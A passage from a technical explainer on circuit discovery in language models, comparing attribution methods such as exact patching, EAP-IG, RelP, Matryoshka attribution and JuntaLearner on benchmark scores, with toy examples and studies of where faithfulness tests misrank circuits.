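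Exact patching of every edge was practical in only three of these settings. It gave the best result on the indirect-object task with GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. With Qwen, though, its CMD on the same task was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the input version of EAP-IG. It also did badly on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where it separated the circuit's edges from the others with an AUC of 0.28, worse than chance. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81 on that model.

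*MIB* offers two explanations. Exact patching was slow, so the researchers used fewer prompts for it, which made its scores noisier. Even exact scores measure the effect of only one replacement at a time, which may not predict the effect of many replacements together.

### Second-order scores on the benchmark

Zhang and Wang ran the same evaluation with HVP and multi-step HVP (MS-HVP), this time scoring each edge on its own isolated path. They covered the six settings that don't involve Llama.

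| Model and task | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: MS-HVP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: MS-HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, colours | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, colours | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

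MS-HVP led on both measures in five of the six settings. The exception was the indirect-object task with Gemma, where EAP-IG had a much higher CPR, at 3.29. This lead came from exaggerating the behaviour, since EAP-IG's circuits on average raised the logit difference to more than three times the full model's level, relative to the baseline. The two methods had practically equal CMD in this setting, and plain EAP did better than both with 0.045.

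The comparison is between isolated paths and a joint path, and it leaves out integrated gradients on isolated paths, so it doesn't show that second derivatives find better circuits than integrated gradients do. It also doesn't show that MS-HVP is practical, because separate scores take far more computation than exact patching. The running times of a few seconds reported earlier are for batched scores, which can produce different circuits.

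Exact patching would have been the natural method to compare with MS-HVP, and the earlier benchmark results allow a rough comparison. The two papers' CPR values for plain EAP differ by less than 0.01 in the three settings where exact patching was run. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30, slightly above MS-HVP. With Qwen, it had 1.21 on that task and 0.85 on colours, well below MS-HVP's 1.76 and 1.33. MS-HVP only approximates the exact effects, so greater accuracy can't explain its higher scores with Qwen. A more likely reason is that exact patching used fewer prompts.

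### RelP: changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP), which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs only one backward pass. It multiplies a gradient by the shift, as attribution patching does, but computes the gradient through a linearised copy of the network. During the backward pass, it treats three quantities as constants: the scaling factor of each normalization layer, the attention weights, and the factor σ(x) in the SiLU activation function, x × σ(x). It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, as GIM does.

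Treating the sigmoid factor in SiLU, xσ(x), as constant gives an exact attribution when the baseline is zero. At x = 2, the output is 1.76 and the true slope is 1.09, so slope times input gives 2.18. Holding σ(2) = 0.88 fixed makes the slope 0.88, and the product is then 1.76, which matches the output. With a baseline of 1, moving the input from 2 to the baseline changes the output by −1.03. The true slope estimates this change as −1.09, which is closer than the −0.88 from the fixed factor.

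Treating the attention weights as constant has a clearer disadvantage, because it gives a score of zero to any component that matters only by changing where later heads attend.

RelP still did well in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to find circuits of individual neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and RelP outperformed integrated gradients with ten backward passes for almost every type of component tested. The paper also reports that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB.

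The choice of component mattered even more. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then combines them into an output vector. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the output vector.

### When exact effects choose the wrong components

A small example shows how exact effects can lead to a bad circuit. Suppose that A, B and C each equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the baseline. A and B are backups for each other, and C makes a small contribution of its own:

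M = (A OR B) + 0.1 × C

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, while removing C lowers M by 0.1. If we choose a one-component circuit by exact effects, we therefore pick C, which recovers 0.1 of the total 1.1, a faithfulness of 9%. Either A or B alone would have reached 91%. Integrated gradients on the joint path give A and B ½ each and C only 0.1, so with these scores we would pick A or B, which is the better choice.

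With components that need each other, the result can be the opposite. Take

M = (A AND B) + 0.6 × C

and look for a circuit with two components. The exact effects have sizes 1, 1 and 0.6, so they select A and B, with a faithfulness of 1/1.6, or 63%. The joint-path scores are ½, ½ and 0.6, so they select C and one of the other two, which is useless without its partner. This circuit reaches only 38%. Neither kind of score is always the better guide, even when a program computes it without any error.

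In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, have such backups. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the logit difference disappears when they replace one group of heads. The primary name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so a ranking by exact effects puts the backups ahead of the heads that normally copy the name.

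The order reverses if the backups can't react. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace a group of heads while pinning some later components to their values from the original run. They call the pinned components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. The primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, averaged over many random choices of witnesses.

### Matryoshka attribution learns the order

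Scoring components one at a time can't solve this problem, and the number of possible sets is far too large to test them all. Matryoshka attribution instead learns a ranking by training on circuits of every size. It works as follows for a model with N components:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a random circuit size k between 1 and N − 1.
3. Turn each score sᵢ into a weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). Here σ is the logistic function, and c is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to k.
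4. Run the model, mixing each component's output with its baseline value in the proportions αᵢ and 1 − αᵢ.
5. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference, and return to step 2.

All components share the constant c, so their ranking is the same at every circuit size. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. Arora and colleagues used 500 training steps to rank components and 5,000 to rank edges, with one backward pass per step.

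The method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. Its average score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led by 46% to 343% in every combination of model and task.

This margin overstates the improvement. The score is a CPR, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer more than fivefold. The training procedure also closely resembles the benchmark's formula, because it maximises the logit difference and draws k uniformly, which gives each circuit size the same linear weight that CPR does. The other gradient-based methods did not optimise for a target like this.

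The method's results were more modest on compactness, where it beat integrated gradients for some types of component and came close behind for others. When Arora and colleagues drew small values of k more often during training, the method overtook integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell.

The learned rankings largely agreed with those of the weaker gradient methods on attention heads and differed mainly in where they placed MLPs. This pattern fits EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement, where it missed the edge to the first MLP.

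### How one training step recovers integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step, averaged over the random choice of k, gives a version of integrated gradients. All scores are equal at the start, so every component has the same weight, t = k/N. Let gᵢ(t) be the rate at which the logit difference rises with component i's weight when all weights equal t. This rate is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the component's output, times the difference between that output and its baseline value.

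Raising the score sᵢ increases the weight αᵢ at the rate t(1 − t), which is the slope of the logistic function. But the weights must still add up to k, so the constant c has to fall, and this lowers all the weights slightly. The net effect is to subtract the average ḡ(t) over all components:

slope for sᵢ = t(1 − t) × (gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t))

Since k is uniformly random, t is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected slope is therefore

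∫₀¹ t(1 − t)(gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t)) dt = ⅙ × ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t)(gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t)) dt

apart from an error of order 1/N. Without the factor 6t(1 − t) and the average ḡ, the last integral would be the integrated gradient of component i's weight as all weights rise together from 0 to 1. The factor averages 1 over the path, is zero at both ends and peaks at 1.5 in the middle. Subtracting ḡ shifts all scores by the same amount, so it leaves the ranking alone.

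For the product x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the integrated gradients of x₁ and x₂ are ⅓ and ⅔. The weighted versions are 0.3 and 0.6, and subtracting their average leaves −0.15 and 0.15. x₂ ranks above x₁ in each case, but the weighting can change the order when one component's influence is concentrated near an end of the path.

The weight depends on how k is drawn. If log k is drawn uniformly, so that small circuits come up more often, the weight becomes 2(1 − t), which emphasises the part of the path where most of the network is still at its baseline values. A third rule makes the weight constant and gives ordinary integrated gradients, except for the subtracted average.

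The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the standard training runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each score's step according to the size of its gradient. With the small stabilising constant used in those runs, only the sign of gᵢ − ḡ affects the first step. A component then gains from being above average over much of the path, regardless of the margin.

Later steps depart further from integrated gradients. Once the scores differ, low-ranked components stay close to their baseline values while gradients are computed for the others. This resembles how a finished circuit is tested, which may be why training helps.

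### Searching for sets that a model needs

The faithfulness test measures what a circuit can do without the rest of the model. It doesn't measure whether the model needs the circuit. In the OR example, A alone has a faithfulness of 91%, but removing A from the full model has no effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this need with a score called kill, which is the performance lost when they replace the circuit itself, divided by the performance lost when they replace all candidate components. A second score, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks, since replacing a general-purpose component may disable many abilities. They summarise both scores on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, for the same reason as Arora and colleagues.

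Their method, JuntaLearner, also learns a ranking by gradient descent, but it draws sets of components to replace instead of sets to keep. It starts with large sets, which can include both a primary component and its backup, then shrinks them to identify the important members. It can also pin random witnesses downstream. On all three models tested, shrinking sets gave better circuits than training on single components throughout. Pinning witnesses helped most on Qwen3-1.7B. Large sets already reveal many interactions, so shrinking sets and pinning witnesses partly serve the same purpose.

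On five tasks with GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner did better on kill and net than EAP-IG and Matryoshka attribution, and at least as well as exact effects of single heads. The result on kill is partly built in, because JuntaLearner usually trains on the loss from replacing a set, which is also the numerator of kill. CMD is a better test because Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not design it. On the benchmark's public test data, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner also scored better on CMD than the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released.

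### Are the discovered circuits stable?

A circuit keeps only the edges ranked above a cutoff, so a tiny change in score can decide whether an edge is included. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, which documents that attribution results change with the choice of prompts and settings. The same method may therefore find circuits with different edges for the same task. Repeating the search on new samples of prompts would show which edges recur.

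### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Comparing circuits by faithfulness assumes that the more faithful one also reproduces the model's behaviour better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's predictions. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for Greater-Than, an end year later than the start year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on these other prompts.

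One study compared the circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and two other search methods on four language-model tasks, including the indirect-object task and Greater-Than. Faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, even though both tests replaced the excluded edges with signals from other prompts.

The search methods aren't the only cause. Geng and colleagues also swapped some components or edges in published circuits for others and compared pairs of the resulting variants. Faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of these pairs on the same four tasks. When they set the excluded signals to zero in the faithfulness test, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit gave a valid end year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

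Some disagreement between the two tests is unavoidable because KL divergence measures changes in probability, whereas the second test registers only changes in the answer. A small shift near a tie can therefore affect one much more than the other. Many of the differences were also small. When signals from other prompts replaced the excluded ones, a misranked variant of the published Greater-Than circuit differed from the original by only 0.33 percentage points on average, which is one answer out of 300 (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals). But this kind of replacement also produced 333 misranked pairs on the four tasks in which the variants differed by at least 5 points.

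Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to replacing the signals outside the circuit. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the whole model, but during the test many of these are replaced with signals from elsewhere. A circuit can score well because it works well with these unfamiliar inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately. To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals. This reversed 96 of the misrankings, but because the cases were selected, the rate doesn't apply to misrankings in general. The held-out test also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it can't show how the circuit's components behave inside the intact model.
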